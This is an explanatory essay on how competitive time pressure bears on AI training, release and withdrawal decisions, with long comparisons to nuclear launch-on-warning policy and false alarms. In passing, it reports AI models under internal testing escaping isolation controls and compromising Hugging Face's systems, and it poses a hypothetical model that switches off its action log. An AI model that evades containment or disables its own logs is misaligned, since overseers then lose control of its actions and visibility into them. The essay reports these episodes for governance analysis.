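# Protecting AI release and pause decisions from the time pressure of competitive races

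## What is decided when an AI model is released, and where does time pressure come from?

A deployment decision is a choice to start using an AI model inside the company that built it, release it outside the company, restrict it or withdraw it. The hardest of these choices fall to frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which train the most capable models. Their closest rivals are usually within a few months of them. A developer that holds a model back for further tests may lose customers and part of its technical lead, but going ahead may mean releasing a model that helps attackers break into computer networks or make biological weapons, or that evades human control. Governments face a similar choice when they consider ordering a company to stop.

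General release is only one of the decisions made about a model. The others come before and after it, and they differ most in how reversible they are.

### From the training run to withdrawal

A model starts as a training run, in which large numbers of chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The run begins with pretraining on vast amounts of text. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. The developer's leadership normally decides when a run begins. Because the new model does not yet exist, they have to base that decision on evidence from its predecessors and on the state of the company's security. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January because it wanted better protection for the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model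 behaves as its developers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it said it was still working towards fully rigorous documents.

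A developer can stop a training run and delete the weights, losing the money and time already spent, but this does not undo anything the model has already done. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models under internal testing got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plan to release the model mainly responsible.

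Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before any public release, including to build the next model. OpenAI treats it as a separate stage in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). According to 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, the model leaves its isolated research environment at this stage and gains access to the internet, the staff's Slack messages, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. Before this step, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as slipping past security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the new model tends to behave. The company can shut off its employees' access at any time, but it will find it harder to trace and remove the code that the model has already written, or the model's contribution to its successor.

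Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The executives responsible for revenue therefore also decide on safety. OpenAI's written rules also cover internal use less fully than public release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, applies to models in external use, and to internal use only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

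In a restricted release, a developer gives a few identified customers access to the model. This is fairly easy to reverse, because the developer knows who has access and runs the model on servers it controls. In June 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and on the same day it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two products share one model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block dangerous ones. A developer can therefore make two deployment decisions about one set of weights.

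General release opens the model to anyone, and the heaviest testing comes before it. At OpenAI, according to 日本時事新聞, this testing includes automated attacks on the safeguards and a review of the alerts the model set off while employees used it. Outside parties also test the most capable models. If the remaining risk exceeds the level OpenAI has defined as acceptable, its rules forbid deployment until further safeguards reduce it. Governments take part mostly by agreement. Anthropic, for example, has promised designated US agencies early access to models that matter for national security, so that the agencies can run their own tests before a broad release.

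Longer testing can change a developer's assessment of a model. OpenAI at first thought that its Astra model might reach "Critical", a threshold in its framework for extreme hacking ability. After more evaluations, it concluded that Astra did, which obliged it to build stronger safeguards (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

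That last point matters most when a developer releases a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it and build on it, as *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes. The developer usually makes this decision alone, and it is the last one the developer controls. It can delete its own download page, but it cannot delete copies on other people's machines or add a classifier to a model that strangers run. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the ability is already public and the developer cannot recall the weights.

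A developer can withdraw a hosted model after release because users reach it only through the developer's servers. The developer normally makes this decision, but in June 2026 the US government forced it. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June, three days after release, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic cut off every user because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The most careful testing came after the withdrawal, when Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal (Axios, *Trump administration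 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and customers regained access the next day.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in finding the bypass harmless, although government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were very strong. Even on Anthropic's account, the episode shows that a hosted release can be withdrawn, but that a rushed withdrawal can cut off more customers than necessary. If the order had allowed a few days to check nationality, American customers might have kept a working product. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what users have already made with it, such as a working attack on a piece of software.

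### Three sources of time pressure

A decision-maker may expect to lose something by deciding later rather than now. This expected loss arises in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

Sometimes an opportunity has a real deadline. Waiting does almost no harm before that date, but after it the opportunity is gone. OpenAI describes a "defender's window" in cybersecurity, a brief period in which the people who protect networks can use advanced AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have tools as good. Delay past the end of this window can make the whole effort pointless. Nobody knows exactly when the window will close, which makes it tempting to treat every day as the last. Commercial windows exist too. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of its Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT,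 and so arguably gave up the chance to have the success that ChatGPT had. The loss was real, but it did not settle the race, since four years later a Claude model held the top score on the index that Raschka uses, discussed below.

More often, each week of delay brings about the same loss as the one before, and no date is special. The loss may be in sales or technical lead; Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. It may also fall on people outside the company, who wait longer for a medicine or a tool. A steady loss is no reason to hurry the deliberation itself, but it can be weighed against the value of learning more. Let c be the loss from a week's delay, p the chance that another week of tests uncovers a fault serious enough to change the decision,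 and H the harm that the change would avert. The extra week is worth taking if p × H is greater than c.

The value of c can rise. Amodei (2026) judged in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If he is right, a developer that delays a release by a week loses more ground to rivals than it would have a year earlier. The acceleration also raises H, because the models under test are more powerful.

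The organisation sets some deadlines itself, such as a launch event, a promise to investors or a slot in the computing schedule. It can move these dates, and missing one does no harm beyond what rescheduling causes. From inside the company, though, such a date looks just like a closing window, because something bad seems to happen once it passes. The start date of Anthropic's postponed training run was a deadline of this kind.

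An invented meeting shows how people can treat the three as one. A developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. In 3 of 400 test runs, the model switched off the log that records its actions, and the safety team wants two more weeks to find out why. The head of marketing objects that the launch event is on Tuesday. The finance director estimates that each week of delay will cost $20 million. The head of security expects a rival to publish the weights of a similar model in six weeks, and before then electricity companies will need three weeks with the developer's model to repair their systems. To the people in the meeting, this feels like one overwhelming reason to launch on Tuesday.

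The pressures are weaker when considered separately. Postponing the launch event would lose a deposit and cause some embarrassment. The window would stay open, because the electricity companies need three weeks and would still have four after a two-week wait. The remaining pressure is the $40 million. If the safety team sees a 1 in 20 chance of finding a fault that would do $2 billion of damage, the two weeks are worth $100 million, which is more than $40 million, so the company should wait. It could also avoid shortening the window by giving the electricity companies restricted access now, on servers it can switch off, and delaying the general release until the question about the logs is answered.

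### How close the competitors are

The distance to the next competitor determines how wide a window is and how much a company loses by waiting a week. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He runs one of these companies, and he gave the figures to show how much a company loses from a six-week delay. Independent measurements are therefore useful, and the best ones cover open-weight models, whose release dates are public.

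*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a common index of benchmarks and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the day of measurement. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. The method also compares only released models, so the gap could be wider or narrower if unreleased ones were counted.

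Estimates of the lag vary with the measure used. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data and raise the scores of models trained on them. A company that looks only at public scores may therefore think a rival is half as far behind as it really is, and hurry unnecessarily.

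A six-week delay is nearly half of the 93 days that separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from the closed frontier, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Two executives who agree on the facts about a model's safety can therefore still disagree about whether to delay its release, because they estimate the lead differently.

### Why nuclear crises are a useful source

Developers have begun to write rules for such moments. A pre-commitment is a rule they adopt before the pressure arrives to limit what they may do once it does. For example, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes setting risk thresholds in advance and being ready to pause if the matching safeguards are missing. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity when a stated trigger is met and sets the terms for restarting. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has an automatic halt for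 research work in which a model reaches the internet.

The record of such rules in AI is short, while the record of nuclear crises covers decades. Nuclear crises are the most studied case of grave decisions made in haste because a rival might act first. Officials on both sides of the Cold War feared that an enemy strike would destroy their missiles on the ground, and some planned to launch on warning, before any warhead had landed. Historians and engineers have since examined the plans, equipment and false alarms in detail, along with many attempts to give leaders more time. The comparison is imperfect because a president might have had minutes where an AI company has weeks, and a company can switch off a hosted model but nobody can call back a ballistic missile. In both cases, though, each side hurries because it expects the other to hurry, and a mistaken belief about the rival can do as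 much damage as a correct one.

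## Why did nuclear planners prepare to decide within minutes?

Nuclear planners prepared to decide within minutes because many of the missiles they feared losing were in fixed underground silos that the enemy could find. Once enemy warheads were on their way, a president had only their flight time to decide whether to fire the missiles or risk losing them. Fear of the other side could also create pressure to act before anyone had launched a missile.

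### How fear of an attack becomes a reason to attack

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could still reason their way into war. In the version that became chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder knows this, which gives him a reason to shoot first. The burglar can work that out too, and each further round of reasoning seems to add to the danger.

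Schelling tried to reproduce this spiral in a game. Each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks by surprise, −0.5 if the other side surprises it, and 0 if both attack at once. Peace is the best result for both, so neither has a reason to attack. He then gave each side some probability of attacking anyway, through irrationality, error or a hidden preference for war, and assumed that both sides know these probabilities. If the probability is 0.2 for each and the other side plans to hold back, a side can expect to score 0.64 if it also plans to hold back and 0.4 if it attacks, so both plan to hold back. If the probability is 0.8, the expected scores are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. With these scores, the switch comes at a probability of 0.5.

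In this game, war is certain above 0.5. Below 0.5, each side can see that the other has no sufficient reason to attack, and the risk stays where it started. Careful reasoning alone therefore does not gradually turn a small fear into a large one, contrary to what the burglar story suggests.

Schelling found that the spiral returns if people act out of nervousness. One man's fright makes him more likely to shoot, which frightens the other and makes him more likely to shoot too. Warning systems can have the same effect even when the leaders are calm. A radar crew may mistake a bomber for a seagull, or a seagull for a bomber. If its commanders demand less evidence before they respond, they will miss fewer bombers but react to more seagulls. A country that grows more afraid of attack has good reason to lower its standard of evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival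 has more to fear and lowers its own standard too.

Both countries would be safer if both demanded more evidence before striking, but they would struggle to enforce such an agreement because neither can observe how long the other would wait in an emergency. Schelling therefore looked for changes that a rival can see. For example, a rich country might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, or visibly give up some of its own ability to attack by surprise.

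Crisis stability is the condition in which no side in a crisis gains by striking first or deciding in haste. In Schelling's account, the balance between two countries that can destroy each other is stable only if neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Two gunfighters who can each kill the other have a strong reason to draw first, but that reason disappears if both are sure to live long enough to return fire accurately. They then also have less need to react quickly to a movement that may mean nothing. By the same logic, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

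Expecting a war to move fast can also weaken crisis stability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that if AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they have time to think, and may adopt faster nuclear launch procedures. It predicts that states will take fewer such risks if they are confident that their own forces would survive a first strike.

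### The minutes between launch and impact

The former missile launch officer Bruce Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, described how the United States would respond to an apparent attack. Satellites and ground radars send the first reports to early-warning crews, who assess whether North America is under attack. An emergency conference then connects the president with the main advisers, if staff can reach them in time, and the head of Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, explains the options. If the president orders a launch, the Pentagon's war room checks a code to confirm the president's identity and sends the order directly to the crews. Blair gives these times:

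| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Flight of a missile from the other side of the planet | 30 minutes |
| Flight of a missile from a submarine much closer to the US | 15 minutes |
| First assessment by the early-warning crews | 3 minutes |
| Briefing of the president | As little as 30 seconds |
| President's deliberation and decision | 6 minutes or less in some high-threat situations |
| Check of the president's code | A few seconds |
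| Preparation and transmission of the order | About 2 minutes |
| Launch checklist of the missile crews | Just over 1 minute |

The silo missiles could leave the ground within five minutes of the president's order. In a 15-minute attack, the assessment and the launch together take about eight minutes, leaving about seven to detect the missiles, connect the call, brief the president and reach a decision.

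A longer missile flight leaves more time to decide, though estimates differ. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's view that a president would have at most 10 minutes to decide after Russia launched 100 land-based missiles. In *Launch Under Attack* (War on the Rocks), Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp estimate up to 20 minutes for land-based missiles but possibly none for missiles fired from a nearby submarine.

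Officials have often overestimated the time available. In 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president and launch many of the bombers and missiles. Twenty years later, a Pentagon study of an attack on the command system itself found that the first strikes on command sites would come only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. It found no combination of equipment and procedures fast enough to get an order out. A president could thus lose the means of giving an order before losing the missiles, which increased the pressure to decide quickly. McNamara's assurance and the study both appear in a collection by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records.

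### Launching before impact or riding out the attack

"Launch on warning" means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" in the same way. But Blair told the National Security Archive that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, used "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for confirmation. The difference depends on what counts as confirmation, which today means that both satellites and radar have detected the incoming missiles. Montoya and Kemp point out that neither can show whether a missile carries an armed nuclear warhead, and they consider "launch on warning" the more accurate name.

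Riding out an attack means absorbing the first strike and deciding on retaliation afterwards. A president who does this knows that the attack is real and could in theory take days or weeks to choose a response. Riding out an attack requires forces that the first strike cannot destroy and a chain of command that still works.

According to a witness, McNamara told an Air Force general in the early 1960s that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary and Kennedy was president. He said he would rather build 10,000 Minuteman missiles, so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate.

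### When does launching look better than waiting?

Comparing expected losses shows why survivable forces matter so much. Let p be the probability that a reported attack is real. Let L be the loss from waiting if it is real, such as missiles destroyed in their silos. L does not include the damage to American cities, because the incoming warheads land whether or not the president launches first. Let C be the loss from launching in error, including the other side's retaliation.

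A president who waits loses L with probability p, an expected loss of p × L. A president who launches pays C if the warning is false, an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Launching looks better only if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

Schelling gives an equivalent rule in a footnote, comparing the odds of an attack, p / (1 − p), with the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack.

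If C is 100 and L is 25, the threshold is 100/125, or 0.8, so a president who is 85% sure of the attack should launch. If survivable forces cut L to 1, the threshold rises to 100/101, or about 0.99, and the same president should wait.

The probability that an alarm is real depends on the political situation as well as on the sensors. Early in the Nixon administration, a White House analyst reported that a new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year. If the satellite never missed a real attack, and real attacks came about once a century in ordinary times, only one alarm in 101 would be real, so p would be about 0.01. In a severe crisis, the president might instead see a 1 in 10 chance of an attack within the week, while the chance of a false alarm that week remained about 1 in 52. The probability that an alarm was real would then be about 0.85, which is above the threshold of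 0.8. The president's greater fear of the enemy would have changed the decision, even though the satellite was no more reliable. If L were 1, the threshold would be 0.99, and the alarm would still fall short of it.

The same comparison applies to an AI developer that hears a rumour that a rival is about to release a powerful model. The developer can wait, even when the rumour is probably true, if coming second would do it little harm, but a weak rumour may make it rush if it thinks coming second would ruin it.

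The formula leaves out several things that mattered to nuclear planners. It treats the decision as now or never, although another two minutes might bring a radar report that changes p. It also ignores that some responses are reversible. President Reagan's directive NSDD 13 required the United States to be ready to launch its bombers on warning because bombers, unlike ballistic missiles, could turn back.

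The formula also requires a value for p, which nobody can calculate reliably in six minutes. Analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas once judged it almost impossible for two different warning systems to give matching false alarms at the same time. That judgment is reasonable if the systems fail independently, but Montoya and Kemp warn that a single fault in shared electronics or software could make both appear to confirm an attack.

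Even L is uncertain, because it depends on what the missiles would achieve. William Odom, a military adviser in the Carter White House, complained in 1979 that the launch-under-attack plan mainly targeted Soviet silos, which would already be empty. If he was right, the United States had less to lose by waiting than planners assumed.

Finally, the calculation leaves out the period before the alarm sounds, when an enemy is deciding whether to attack. Supporters of launch on warning care mainly about that period.

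### The debate over vulnerable silos

By the late 1960s, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines. During the 1970s, a group of prominent hawks warned of a "window of vulnerability" in which accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the silos. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) recounts how they obtained an outside review of the intelligence. The review leaned towards worst-case estimates and skewed later CIA estimates in the same direction. Soviet records later showed that the missiles were still not accurate enough to destroy the silos in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed. American planners had therefore overestimated the threat to the silos for more than a decade.

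Planners still looked for a remedy. The Congressional Research Service (1981) surveyed ways to base the MX, a new ten-warhead missile, including aircraft, missile defences, multiple shelters and launch on warning. Von Hippel, citing the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), describes the Pentagon's plan for transporters to move 200 missiles among 5,000 shelters along 8,000 miles of special roads, to hide the missiles' locations from the Soviet Union. Nevada and Utah, the proposed host states, rejected the plan. The Pentagon eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing silos and relied on launch under attack, which was cheap, as an "interim" measure that was still in place in 2024.

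Another argument for launch on warning, besides cost, was that it could deter an attack. Harold Brown, who later became defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the ability to launch on warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". Soviet planners would have to consider that their warheads might land on empty silos while American missiles were already on their way to the Soviet Union. The deterrent required only that they be unable to rule out a launch on warning. The physicist Richard Garwin took up the idea in "Launch Under Attack to Redress Minuteman Vulnerability?" (1979/80). According to the National Security Archive, he saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence. NSDD 13 relied on the same uncertainty. It stated that the United States would not depend irrevocably on launch on warning, but that Soviet planners should remain unsure how the United States would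 respond.

Adam Lowther and Derek Williams, in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, add that missiles able to launch at once force Russia to use far more of its arsenal in an attack. If American missiles were slow to launch, Russia could fire one wave, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and then strike only those. Because the missiles can launch at once, Russia must try to destroy all of them in a single strike. Lowther and Williams also doubt that other American forces would make up for losses in the silos, since submarines in port and bombers that are not on alert are vulnerable to a surprise attack, even a non-nuclear one. Kroenig (2018), in *The Case for the US ICBM Force*, similarly argues that silo missiles help deter attack and reassure allies.

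On this view, the option is worth having even if no president ever uses it. It may lower the yearly chance of a deliberate attack, but it adds some chance of a launch in response to a false alarm, and nobody has measured either effect. Assuming both kinds of war would be equally destructive, the option makes the country safer only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than it raises the chance of a mistaken launch.

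Lowther and Williams think the risk of a mistaken launch is very small, because whenever one safeguard failed, another worked. That record is reassuring, but it covers too few years to show that the risk is negligible. If the chance of a mistaken launch were 1% a year, there would be about a two in three chance of going 40 years without one.

Montoya and Kemp dispute the deterrent benefit. They simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silo missiles, assuming that every Russian warhead worked perfectly. About 205 missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived an attack with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles. They estimate that the United States would need about 300 of its 400 missiles to target Russian nuclear forces, mostly silos, leaving 100 for other targets. After an all-out attack the Russian silos would be empty, so the 102 surviving missiles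 could cover the remaining targets. The United States would also still have about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

These results do not fully address the argument about a second wave, because each simulated attack came all at once. But a second wave is a serious threat only if the missiles that survive the first wave cannot launch afterwards. Montoya and Kemp want the president to wait until sensors confirm a nuclear detonation, and the missiles could stay ready to fire during that wait. Lowther and Williams assume that the United States could credibly give up the option of launching early only by making the missiles slower to launch. Much of their disagreement with Montoya and Kemp depends on that assumption. A Russian build-up would strengthen the case for launching early, since Russia could then attack the silos and still hold many warheads in reserve.

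Other critics objected to the demand that the option places on a president. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that the ability to launch under attack might strengthen deterrence, but rejected it as a way of keeping the missile force effective. It concluded that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a ...". Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became defense secretary, listed a launch prompted by faulty sensors among the common worries about the strategy. *Launch under Attack* (Steinbruner, 1984) treated the pressure to adopt the strategy as a sign that the nuclear balance was becoming less stable.

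Blair argued that having the option to launch under attack pushes the president towards using it. General Lee Butler, who led Strategic Command in the early 1990s, said that official policy allowed for riding out an attack but that the military never accepted this in its operations. Commanders could not guarantee the required damage to enemy forces if the president waited, so they built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Blair calls this "jamming" the president. The checklists, the short briefing and the expectations of everyone on the call all favour an immediate launch, even though the president is formally free to wait. The United States kept the ability to launch under attack, although its 2022 nuclear review stated that the country "does not rely on" it for a credible response.

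## What did false alarms show about decisions made in minutes?

Nuclear warning systems have produced many false alarms, and no country has launched a missile in response. In the best-documented cases, officers rejected the alarm within minutes because they could check it against something else, such as a separate sensor or their own idea of what a real attack would look like. Most of these checks were made when neither side expected a war, so they are weaker evidence of how people would respond in a crisis.

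### How often the American system raised an alarm

Two false alarms in June 1980 led the Senate to investigate NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described three levels of emergency conference. Duty officers hold a missile display conference when a sensor picks up something ambiguous. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in senior officers, and the armed forces take first steps to survive an attack. The third level, a missile attack conference, brings in the president.

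| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The satellites look for the heat of missile engines, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Over the 18 months, a possible threat came up about once every four days. Only four went to the second level. Two of those began with real objects: a rocket body falling out of orbit, and a Soviet training launch in March 1980 in which one missile at first seemed to be heading for the United States.

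Computers and communications equipment could also produce a false warning when nothing was in the sky. NORAD spokesmen thought this might happen two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no record of such faults before June 1980.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine missiles heading for North America. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a simulated attack used for testing had entered the live warning display. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. According to Brown, a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.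 The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD's own assessment took eight minutes, more than half of the 15-minute flight time that Blair gives for a submarine missile.

Low tension with Moscow at the time also helped, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that staff were sceptical from the beginning. Fighter aircraft still took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces raised their alert level, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

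NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Press reports, however, blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape.

A faulty chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, and soon afterwards 200. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), bomber crews received orders to start their engines in less than two minutes. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for 12 minutes, then showed 200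 missiles, and later 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers had reason to reject the data because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under the standing procedures, such a conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

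The doubts may also have been slow to reach the White House. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces an account by Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary. In it, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning and told that the Soviets had launched about 250 missiles, and then that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when his assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive placed the call in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the 2:26 a.m. alarm better. If Kimball is right and Gates's second-hand account is accurate, Brzezinski was preparing for all-out war well after the command posts had concluded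 that the data were wrong.

Technicians then installed software to catch the error. The software failed on 6 June, when NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD later changed the format of its test messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. This check took little time, and on 3 June it would have shown that the sensors had detected nothing.

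Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer, had less evidence to check his alarm against. In September 1983, his equipment reported five American land-based missiles that would arrive in perhaps 20 minutes. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains that sunlight reflecting off unusual clouds had set off the sensors. Petrov did not recommend a response because he reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, since five missiles could do little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would provoke retaliation. His reasoning was sensible but could have been wrong, since a small strike might have been aimed at the Soviet leadership. Relations were also far worse than in 1979. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner that month. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a secret American review later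 concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" that year.

The Norwegian case went further up the chain of command. On 25 January 1995, a large weather rocket launched off the coast of Norway looked to Russian radar crews like the start of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system in response, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The rocket resembled a Trident missile fired from a submarine, which would have left at most about 15 minutes to respond. Russia's leaders decided not to retaliate. Much less is publicly known about who doubted this alarm and why than about doubts in the American cases, for which the Pentagon has released its memos.

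### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Most alarms are false when attacks are much rarer than faults. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 10 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect about 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

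With a second, equally good sensor that fails independently of the first, both sensors would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, but they would both give a false alarm on the same day only about 10 times. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real is therefore 98 in 108, or about 91%. If the first reports an attack and the second shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. The American officers were in roughly the latter position in 1979 and 1980, so they had good reason to be confident that the alarms were false.

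This benefit depends on the sensors failing independently. If a shared part caused one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms, both sensors would give a false alarm together about 1,000 times, and the chance that a double alarm was real would drop from 91% to about 9%. Waiting for the second sensor also leaves less time to decide. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates that a Russian leader facing land-based missiles would most likely have 16 minutes to decide if one type of sensor is enough, but 11 minutes if the leader waits for both.

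If a crisis raises the chance of an attack on a given day to 1 in 100, an alarm from a single sensor is real about 91% of the time, the same figure as for two sensors in calm times. NORAD's procedures had a similar effect. Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence could already count as one of the two, so a single faulty sensor could supply the other. NORAD also worried that a sensor that stopped working might have been sabotaged, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat the failure itself as a sign of attack.

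Such a rule works only if leaders judge the political danger correctly. If they think the daily chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will be 91% sure that an alarm is real when the actual chance is about 9%. Their 91% is above the 80% launch threshold in the earlier example. An AI developer that overestimates a rival's progress can make the same kind of mistake.

Petrov's check worked differently because he looked at what the alarm reported. Suppose that only 1 in 50 real attacks would start with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few. Even if he had started out thinking the alarm was 50% likely to be real, the number of missiles should have lowered that to about 4%.

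### Estimates of the risk of war by mistake

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of war from the alarm counts. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated the chance that, during a crisis, a serious false alarm would remain unexplained until leaders ran out of time. They did not estimate how often crises occur, so their result was not a yearly risk of war. Barrett and colleagues later adapted their method and used the same American records for 1977 to 1983, in which the number of missile display conferences ranged from 43 to 255 a year.

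The method compares how long staff need to explain an alarm with how long leaders have to decide. If explanations take y minutes on average and leaders have w minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−w/y). In an invented example where explanations take three minutes on average, about 1 alarm in 150 would outlast a 15-minute limit, but about 1 in 7 would outlast a six-minute limit. Over a month-long crisis with eight alarms, cutting the limit by 60%, from 15 minutes to six, would raise the chance of at least one unexplained alarm more than tenfold, from about 5% to 69%.

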